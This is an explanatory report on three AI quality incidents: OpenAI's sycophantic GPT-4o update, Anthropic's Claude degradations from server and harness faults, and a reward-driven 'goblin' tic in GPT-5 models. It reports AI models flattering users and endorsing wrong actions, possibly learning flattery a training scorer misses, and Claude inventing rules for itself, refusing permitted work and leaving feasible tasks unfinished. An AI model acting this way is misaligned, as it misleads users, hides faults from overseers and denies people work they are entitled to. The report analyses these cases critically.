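| Willingness to use the chatbot again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 10% lower |

A product team that measured only the first two rows would choose the flattering chatbot. The last row shows that flattery also harms people who can't rate the chatbot's answers, such as the friend or partner who doesn't get an apology. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a disapproving answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one.

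Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, so some of the difference may come from the disapproval rather than the flattery. All the participants were in the United States, and most of the results are intentions they stated right after a single conversation. The experiments support the claim that flattery wins approval while distorting judgement, but they do not measure long-term harm.

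Other models were sycophantic too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several developers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

### Who gained from the flattery

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people use ChatGPT, though many of its researchers still saw little point in doing so. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the April update had done best in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company pays attention to return rates because they show whether ChatGPT is useful. Return rates often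 do reflect usefulness, but flattery can also raise them.

The incentive mismatch here differs from the refund assistant's because the user's incentives initially align with the developer's. Unlike a customer wrongly refused $40, who knows she has lost something, a person told that a bad idea is brilliant feels better at once, rewards the chatbot for it, and may never find out that the advice was poor.

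This pressure continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less flattering, and many users protested that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo included the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

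OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Dupré, 2026) reports the company's statement that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much, leaves behind lawsuits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials had also had difficulty containing the model's potential for harm. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and other harm to ChatGPT users. The lawsuits do not prove that the model caused the harm, and they are not limited to the version that was live for a few days in April 2025.

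Lawsuits and bad publicity give OpenAI a strong reason to look for sycophancy, though they usually come long after the usage figures. They can also give outsiders access to its records. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Those documents could show how the company weighed the two.

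### Why user feedback still matters

User feedback helped cause the fault but also exposed it within days, so developers should not ignore what users tell them. People posted conversations in which ChatGPT praised whatever they wrote. One user asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Another reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

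These reports contained much more information than a rating. A thumbs-up records only that someone liked an answer, while a posted conversation lets other people judge whether the answer was good. Users could also compare their experiences and test the model with deliberately bad ideas. A few hundred critics can expose a fault this way even if most users are happy, whereas their ratings would barely change the average across all users.

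Ratings are also useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In the example above, they correctly favour the accurate chatbot over the overly critical one. A developer that ignored ratings would have to rely on its staff's taste, which can also be wrong. Some people had serious reasons to value GPT-4o's warmth. One man told The Wall Street Journal that the chatbot had talked him out of suicide.

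But public complaints work best when the flattery is blatant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who recognised the flattery, often attributed it to a deliberate strategy to keep them engaged, and in some cases began using the chatbot only for practical tasks. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, frequently described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and people who see it that way have no reason to report it.

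### What became of the promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and it did. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, the main version of GPT-5 scores 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in early A/B tests on real traffic and found that it had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Adding this measurement to the A/B tests is probably the more important improvement, because the April tests lacked it.

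OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so Goodhart's law applies again. A model penalised for flattery that the scorer detects may learn flattery that the scorer misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, welcomes the reduction but warns that flattery could become more dangerous if people no longer notice it. OpenAI did not explain how much the training scorer differed from the one used in the test. If they were similar, the test may overstate the improvement.

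Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes two independent studies in which later GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4o on safety or were less likely to reinforce delusions. But Stanford researchers found that agreeing too readily with users is one of three known weaknesses of language models that have grown worse over the years, according to Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

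OpenAI has also become more open about smaller updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and its release notes contained little detail. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared two dated versions of the default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (August 2026), a system card for an incremental update, identifies versions by month and lists which products still use the older ones. This makes it much easier to connect a change in behaviour with a change of model.

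OpenAI's promise of opt-in testing is harder to assess, because the company had said only that it planned to let volunteers try new models "in some cases", and the live figures for GPT-5 came from ordinary A/B tests. Volunteers could explain what they dislike instead of just clicking a button, but they would probably be unusually keen users and might miss problems that affect other people.

OpenAI's most important commitment was to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this commitment, because a launch that never happens usually leaves no public record. An update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, offers a partial test. OpenAI released the update on 29 October 2026 to make answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that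 the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a mental-health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7.

OpenAI disclosed these declines, as it had promised, although it showed the factual error rates only in a chart. It did not consider the declines serious enough to stop the release, and the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model. But OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two October versions flatter people, so users have to rely on its word for the update's main benefit.

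## Two periods of degraded answers from Claude, 2025 and 2026

The flattering version of GPT-4o was a new model that reached ChatGPT's users within two days, so they could all report the same problem. Anthropic's Claude gave poor answers during two longer periods, in August and September 2025 and in March and April 2026, although the models themselves had not changed. The faults were in the servers that ran the models and in the harness around them, and each fault affected only some users. Anthropic later published a post-mortem of each period, in which its engineers explained what went wrong and why it took so long to fix.

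### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The same question can therefore run on different hardware and software from one day to the next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

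| Fault | Start | Share of traffic | Symptom | Fix | Time until fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers | New routing from 4 September | 30 days |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Not published | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback, complete on 2 September | 3 days for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 8 for Sonnet 4 |
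| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Not published | The likeliest next token sometimes missing | Rollback on 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | About 10 and 18 days |

Anthropic doesn't give the date on which its engineers recognised each cause, so the last column is an upper limit on the detection delay.

The misrouting sent some requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, sent many more there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The corrected routing did not reach all of these services until 18 September.

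The corrupted tokens came from a speed optimisation on the TPU servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Anthropic soon noticed a problem with its largest models. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes a notice saying that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers for 56.5 hours, that Anthropic had rolled back the change responsible, and that it had since found the same issue in Opus 4. The dates match those of the corrupted tokens, so this was probably the same fault. Even so, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted tokens until 2 September. IsDown, a site that tracks outages, lists the episode in *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) as a minor one lasting about nine hours.

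The compiler fault was the hardest to diagnose. Claude normally picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token. This happened because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which could rank different tokens highest. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch in precision and removed the workaround, but the workaround had also been hiding a second bug.

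To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the highest-ranking tokens. For some batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together), the method returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after this step and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the fault on its small model Haiku 3.5, and rolled back the change on Opus 3 after noticing user reports that matched the fault. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change on that model as a precaution.

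### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems in the second period to changes to the harness of Claude Code and two related products. The servers worked normally. Anthropic did not publish the share of traffic that each change affected.

| Change | Start | Symptom | Fix | Time until fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | Less thorough work | Higher default from 7 April | 34 days |
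| Lost reasoning history | 26 March | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | New version on 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | Worse code | Removal on 20 April | 4 days |

*Reasoning effort* is a setting that determines how much work Claude does on a request. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that it covers how many files Claude reads, which tools it uses, how long it thinks and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster. Because Anthropic knew about this change from the start, the 34 days are the time it took to decide that it had made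 the wrong trade-off.

A bug caused Claude to lose its reasoning history. The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it did things. The harness also caches processed input to make the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when a user takes a long break. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that there would be less to reprocess. Instead, the harness deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

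Suppose a programmer asks Claude to repair a payment system, and Claude works out that it must not rename a field because the accounting software uses it. When the programmer returns from lunch, Claude can still see which files it edited, but its reasoning about the field may be gone, so it could rename the field. Repeatedly deleting the reasoning also prevented the cache from working, which is probably why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

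The length limit was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a procedure called *ablation*. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Ablation was useful here because it tests a line together with the rest of the prompt, and the damage came from this line in combination with other changes. OpenAI had tested the parts of its GPT-4o update separately and missed their combined effect.

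### Why real faults looked like noise

People constantly complain about AI models, and Willison notes that complaints about declining quality often turn out to be unfounded. In both periods, Anthropic at first struggled to distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback.

Overlapping faults made this worse. On 1 April 2026, a Claude Code user on default settings who had just returned from lunch had two problems at once, while a colleague who had set the effort to high and worked without a break had neither. If they had compared their experiences, they would have found no pattern. Fixing one fault also didn't stop complaints about the others, so a successful fix could appear to have failed.

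In 2025, Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each and 0.8% of the messages, or 160, go to a faulty server. If each message is routed independently, about 148 people are affected, and most of them get only one bad answer. If the routing is completely sticky, eight people get all the bad answers, 20 each. Those eight will say the service is broken, and almost everyone else will tell them it works fine. Claude's routing was somewhere between these extremes.

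Anthropic's tests also missed much of the damage because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If it runs its program and gets a syntax error, it can usually correct the line. A benchmark that checks only the finished program counts this as a success, even though the user waited longer.

Anthropic's staff used the product themselves, but this did little to help them find the problems in 2026. Many used a *build* (a particular compiled version of the software) meant for testing new features, not the one customers had. An experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made the history bug harder to reproduce. Some staff tested public builds but also missed the bug, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, as well as several kinds of automated tests. Finding and confirming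 the cause took more than a week.

Privacy controls slowed the 2025 investigation too. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, so engineers often couldn't examine the answers that people were complaining about.

### How many answers it takes to see a fault

A fault in a small share of the traffic is hard to detect even if someone grades every answer correctly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20% of answers normally fail and that a faulty server adds 30 percentage points, so half of its answers fail. To compare two groups of answers, such as those from before and after a change, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is:

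n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal failure rate and d is the difference between the groups. With this many answers, a test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The difference between two measured failure rates has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n) from chance variation, and d has to be about 2.8 times that, which is 1.96 to reach the 5% threshold plus 0.84 to reach it four times out of five. Solving for n gives the factor of 2 × 2.8², or about 16, in the formula.

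| Comparison | Difference in failure rate | Judged answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, with 0.8% affected | 0.24 points | 444,000 |
| All traffic, with 16% affected | 4.8 points | 1,100 |
| Faulty server pool against a healthy one | 30 points | 28 |

The required number depends on the square of the share. When the affected share grows 20-fold, from 0.8% to 16%, the number falls 400-fold. (The 28 is slightly too low, because answers vary more when half of them fail. A fuller formula gives about 36.)

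If every answer is labelled with the server pool that produced it, an engineer can sample about 3,500 answers at random and find 28 from the faulty pool, even if it handles only 0.8% of the traffic. She then needs to grade only those 28 and another 28 from other pools.

She has to know which pool to examine. If she instead checks 50 pools at the 5% level, she can expect two or three false alarms. A stricter level of 0.1% for each pool avoids this but raises the requirement to about 61 answers per pool, or roughly 3,000 graded answers for all 50. That is still less than 1% of what a before-and-after comparison of all traffic would need.

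The same formula helps explain how a 3% drop can go undetected through weeks of testing. If the drop is three percentage points on a test with a 20% failure rate, engineers would need about 2,800 tasks with each version of the prompt to detect it reliably. With 500 tasks, they could reliably detect only a drop of about seven points. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces these numbers, because it removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others.

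### Tags, live tests and gradual releases

Each of the six faults affected an identifiable part of the traffic, which engineers could have isolated if they had recorded the right properties with each answer.

| Fault | Properties to record |
|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Server pool and length of the input |
| Corrupted tokens | Type of chip and build of the server software |
| Compiler fault | Type of chip, build and batch size |
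| Lower default effort | Effort setting |
| Lost reasoning history | Claude Code version and whether the session had been idle for an hour |
| Length limit | Version of the system prompt |

Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, propose a similar scheme in which every answer carries identifiers for the model, the prompt template, the safety filters, any search index and the settings that control word choice. Software would then look for shifts in the answers, such as more refusals or shorter texts, and compare their timing with a log of changes. They write that mainstream systems for running models do neither. These identifiers would have separated the answers affected by the length limit, but they don't include the server pool or chip type, which engineers needed in 2025.

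Tags also partly avoid the conflict with privacy, because they contain no conversation text. An engineer can see without reading any chats that one server pool has three times as many thumbs-down ratings as the others.

Tests have to run on the systems that customers use. Anthropic regularly tested its models in 2025, but it did not run quality tests continuously on live servers. A test on a correctly configured server can't reveal that customers' requests are going to other servers. Sending test questions through the ordinary route would help, but only one in 125 would reach a pool that receives 0.8% of the traffic, so engineers also need to test each pool directly. They could also have caught the misrouting without judging any answers, by setting an alarm for short requests that arrived at servers meant for long ones.

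In a *canary release*, a developer gives a new version to a small group first and extends it to everyone if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic already did this in 2025, but the method only works if the developer's tests can detect the fault, and Anthropic's tests didn't pick up the decline. A few dozen graded answers are enough if a new version harms every answer in the group, but the developer again needs 444,000 if it harms only 0.8% of them. Some faults also take time to appear. The history bug started only after an hour's break, so a trial of a few minutes would not have revealed it. Anthropic has since promised *soak periods*, in which a change stays with a limited group for longer before wider release.

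Complaints are much more useful when engineers can link them to changes. Negative reports jumped on 29 August 2025, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic's staff did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed routine. A log showing complaints and changes on one timeline would have made the coincidence obvious, though a company that makes many changes a day will see many coincidences. Recording the server pool with each complaint would have shown which coincidence mattered.

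### Speed and cost against quality

Five of the six faults involved an attempt to save time or computing power. The corrupted tokens came from a speed optimisation, the compiler fault lay in a fast approximation, and all three changes to Claude Code were meant to reduce delays or the number of tokens. These aims are reasonable and also benefit users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, said that for most users medium effort was a "sweet spot" that balanced intelligence against delay and cost.

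But the savings are much easier to measure than the harm. Suppose medium effort saves one minute on each of 100 tasks but makes two more of them fail, and the user loses an hour to each failure. Users lose 20 minutes overall, but a dashboard of response times shows only the 100 minutes saved. One person replied to bcherny that he had not known about the new default until the quality collapsed, and that repairing the results took him perhaps a day.

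An average over most tasks is also a poor measure of performance on the most difficult ones. Someone who asks for a small change to a web page may prefer a quick answer, while an engineer working on a compiler may need all the reasoning available. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default. Some were probably satisfied, and others may not have known what the setting did.

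Anthropic and its users also have different incentives here, because many Claude Code users pay a flat monthly fee. Anthropic saves money when Claude thinks less, while users have to deal with the mistakes in the code. Customers can leave, however, and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. In 2025 Anthropic chose quality over a small saving when it replaced the fast approximation with an exact method. The decision was easier because its engineers had found that the exact method had become faster.

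### A denial that outsiders could not check

In both periods, users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power, and Anthropic denied it. Anthropic said in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, that it never intentionally lowers quality because of demand or other factors. A user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), pointed out that the faults coincided with new usage limits and demanded the change logs, the routing percentages and the exact time of each release. Eight days later, Anthropic published its post-mortem, which included some of the percentages and most of the dates, but no change logs.

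The second dispute was more bitter. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power after a surge in demand. Cherny replied that a pop-up had told users about the lower default, and that Anthropic had made the change because users had complained about how many tokens Claude was using. Ten days later, after the post-mortem, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that many users felt "gaslit" because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure but the faults had specific technical causes.

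Part of the disagreement is about what counts as making a model worse. The models' weights stayed the same, and Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were justified but that the harness caused the problems. From a user's point of view, Anthropic had deliberately changed a setting, and Claude did less work as a result. Anthropic made the change openly and its stated reasons are plausible, but lower computing costs would also have been a reason for it.

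The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, she analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from reading several files before making a change to editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that the number of times Claude gave up early, avoided responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

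Cherny objected that Claude Code had stopped displaying its reasoning text in February, so the stored files made it look as if Claude was thinking less than it was. This weakens her estimates of reasoning depth, but it doesn't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing. Her data also cover only her own team's work, which may have changed. She placed the start of the decline in February, before any of the three faults. Cherny also mentioned that Claude began deciding for itself how long to think on 9 February, a change Anthropic does not count among the faults.

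Laurenzo could do this analysis because Claude Code stores session records on the user's computer. Users had nothing comparable during the 2025 faults, which were on Anthropic's servers. The outside statistical tests described earlier would have missed the 2026 faults if run through the API, which was unaffected.

Other outside measurements were less informative. Some users pointed to falling benchmark scores, but Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the runs had used different sets of tasks. Where the tasks overlapped, he found only small differences. Nolan cites the head of a security firm who said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks, but she doesn't report how many tasks the team examined. She also cites tests by the security company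 Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, hardly more than the 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

The bugs account for most of the symptoms, so a post-mortem can explain the decline without assuming that it was deliberate. Outsiders still can't rule out deliberate degradation, because they can't inspect the servers or the internal discussions behind a change.

### What happened afterwards

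After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous quality tests on live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. In 2026 it said it could immediately confirm that its API and servers were unaffected, which suggests that it had done some of this work. But the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, and monitoring the servers did not protect users from them.

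In April 2026, Anthropic promised changes to how it managed the harness. More staff would use the exact public build, and Anthropic would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt and gradually release changes that might reduce intelligence. It also planned to give its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. With that access, Opus 4.7 had found the history bug in a retrospective test, while Opus 4.6 had not. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on code without bugs.

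There is some evidence that Anthropic has released changes gradually since then. Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week project in August in which engineers put risky changes behind nearly 200 *feature flags*, switches that turn a feature on or off without a new release. The riskiest changes went to employees first. Anthropic says that none of the changes caused an incident for customers or had to be undone. However, the project was about the app's speed, which is easier to measure than the quality of answers. Releasing changes to employees first also conflicts slightly with the promise to put more staff on the public build, because staff and customers use different versions for a while.

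The trade-off over effort came up again in September 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with medium effort as the default. Opus 5 had defaulted to high. This time Anthropic documented the change in its guide for developers, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*. Anthropic says the new model at medium effort matches or beats the old one at high effort on coding and office work. If an app's developer never chose an effort level, the app still switches to medium without any change to its code.

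In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited how well its model Fable 5 answered requests about building advanced language models for the first two days after its release. The Russian report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) says that the possible methods included altering users' prompts and steering the model's internal calculations, and that users saw no warning. Anthropic abandoned the practice on 10 June, and its spokesman Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake. Anthropic limited the answers for safety, not to save computing power, but doing so is hard to reconcile with its statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models.

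These limits affected about 0.03% of traffic. Under the same illustrative assumptions as before, someone comparing random answers would need about 316 million answers per group to notice the limits. Only people who regularly sent the affected kinds of requests had a realistic chance of noticing them.

In late November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially on AI research. Arbus denied this and blamed excessive caution. He said that during long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Anthropic had found a related problem in its own tests of Mythos 5.2, a model built on the same base as Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions on open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty. In programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6%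 to 13% of the medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

Anthropic had also trained Fable 5.2 to be worse at some tasks that could speed up the development of new AI systems. When a research task stops halfway, the user can't tell whether the cause is this limit, excessive caution or an ordinary error. Asking Claude doesn't help. RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* cites Drew Breunig, a company founder, who says the model almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its decision was correct.

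An ordinary technical failure in the same week was much easier to deal with. On 27 November, requests to Fable 5.2 began returning errors. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) shows that the company announced it had deployed a fix six minutes after announcing that engineers had identified the cause. Software can count error messages, but someone has to judge whether a task that Claude left unfinished was feasible. Arbus asked users with such cases to send Anthropic their session identifiers, which the command "/status" displays, so that engineers could look up what had happened.

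## How a verbal habit spread through the GPT-5 models

Anthropic fixed most of its faults by undoing a change to the servers or the harness. A fault in training can outlast the model it began in, because developers use text written by one model to train the next. In a harmless example, OpenAI's GPT-5 models used more and more metaphors about goblins and gremlins over several months. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), users reported phrases such as "sensible little goblin" and "brutal little goblin of a dynamic". In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to one of the rewards it used in training.

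### Two words and one setting

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked that the check include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

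OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. One "little goblin" in an answer does no harm, and no test score had dropped sharply. OpenAI has published only the relative increase, so the word may also have been very rare. If one answer in 10,000 contained "goblin" before the launch, fewer than three in 10,000 did afterwards.

GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise in the use of "goblin" in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reported that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and found that it was especially common in responses to users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. Nerdy's system prompt told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin".

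These two percentages are enough to compare the rates. The table assumes a million responses with 600 mentions.

| Setting | Responses | Mentions of "goblin" | Mentions per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 25,000 | 400 | 160 |
| All others | 975,000 | 200 | 2.05 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 600 | 6 |

The rate under Nerdy is about 78 times the rate in all other traffic (160 / 2.05). The total of 600 is invented, but any other total would give the same ratio.

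OpenAI reasoned that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly across the settings. That is plausible, but the concentration of mentions in the Nerdy setting doesn't identify the cause by itself. The Nerdy prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose it may talk about fantasy games more than others do. A third of the mentions also came from responses without the Nerdy setting.

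### The reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI next used its programming agent, Codex, to compare answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning and that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Both groups of answers were for the same tasks, so users' interest in fantasy games can't explain the difference in scores.

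OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI already had a reason to suspect this reward, because the habit was concentrated in the setting that the reward was meant to shape. If OpenAI had instead picked the most suspicious of many rewards, this would be fairly weak evidence.

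A slight preference can have a large effect over a long training run. If the word "goblin" starts out in one answer in 10,000 and each round raises the odds of it appearing by 10%, it will appear in more than one answer in 100 after 50 rounds.

The comparison doesn't prove that the word itself raised the scores. The reward may have favoured playful answers, which happened to mention goblins more often. Engineers could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. The habit could have grown either way, because reinforcement learning makes every part of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that didn't raise its score.

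### From one setting to all of them

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it still had to explain why goblins also appeared without it. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. In the example above, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 80 to 160 mentions per 10,000 responses, the rate without it would double from about one to two. The ratio would stay at 78, so an engineer who watched only the concentration figure would not see the habit spreading.

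OpenAI proposes a feedback loop:

1. A reward favours playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model produces the tic even more readily.

The fourth step matters most for later models. Removing a reward ends its direct effect, but the text it encouraged stays in the training data. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

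This evidence fits the loop but doesn't show how much each step contributed. Two rates can rise together because one causes the other, or because something else, such as another reward, raises both. The strongest test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and with and without the creature examples. OpenAI describes no such runs. In *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI's account lacks absolute rates, confidence intervals and a breakdown by type of task. Users may also have copied the model's style and fed it back through their own messages.

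An independent experiment shows that a habit trained in one setting sometimes spreads to others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. After training under a playful persona, the habit stayed mostly under that prompt, where the rate of mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others. The habit spread much further after training under "You are a helpful assistant". One model mentioned goblins in 56% of answers with that prompt and 39% with the others.

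The models' earlier training also affected how widely the habit spread. When Zhao and colleagues taught the habit only under specific system prompts, the average gap between settings was 63.5 points. When they first taught it without a system prompt, the gap after the later training was 4.8 points. Some of this is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the models to mention goblins by default. But that stage also made a different habit, sycophancy, spread more widely in later training, reducing its gap from 20.7 points to 7.4. This supports OpenAI's general point that rewards for one personality can affect others. It is weaker evidence about GPT-5 itself, because the models in the study were much smaller and learned to mention goblins from examples instead of rewards.

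In the same study, the researchers contained the habit by mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. The figure fell from 39% to 4%, while the habit remained strong under the prompt used in training.

### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the cause was found. GPT-5.5 came out in April without a Nerdy setting and still used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit clearly no longer depended on users choosing that personality.

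Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI added an instruction that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", with an exception for when the creature was clearly relevant. This suppressed the habit in Codex but did not remove it from the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* reports that users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate agent tool, found that it kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins.

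The instruction also revealed the problem to outsiders. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who inferred from the instruction that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. Wired covered the instruction on 28 April, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day. Outsiders could see the odd answers and the attempted fix, but only OpenAI had the reward scores, the training data and the breakdown by personality.

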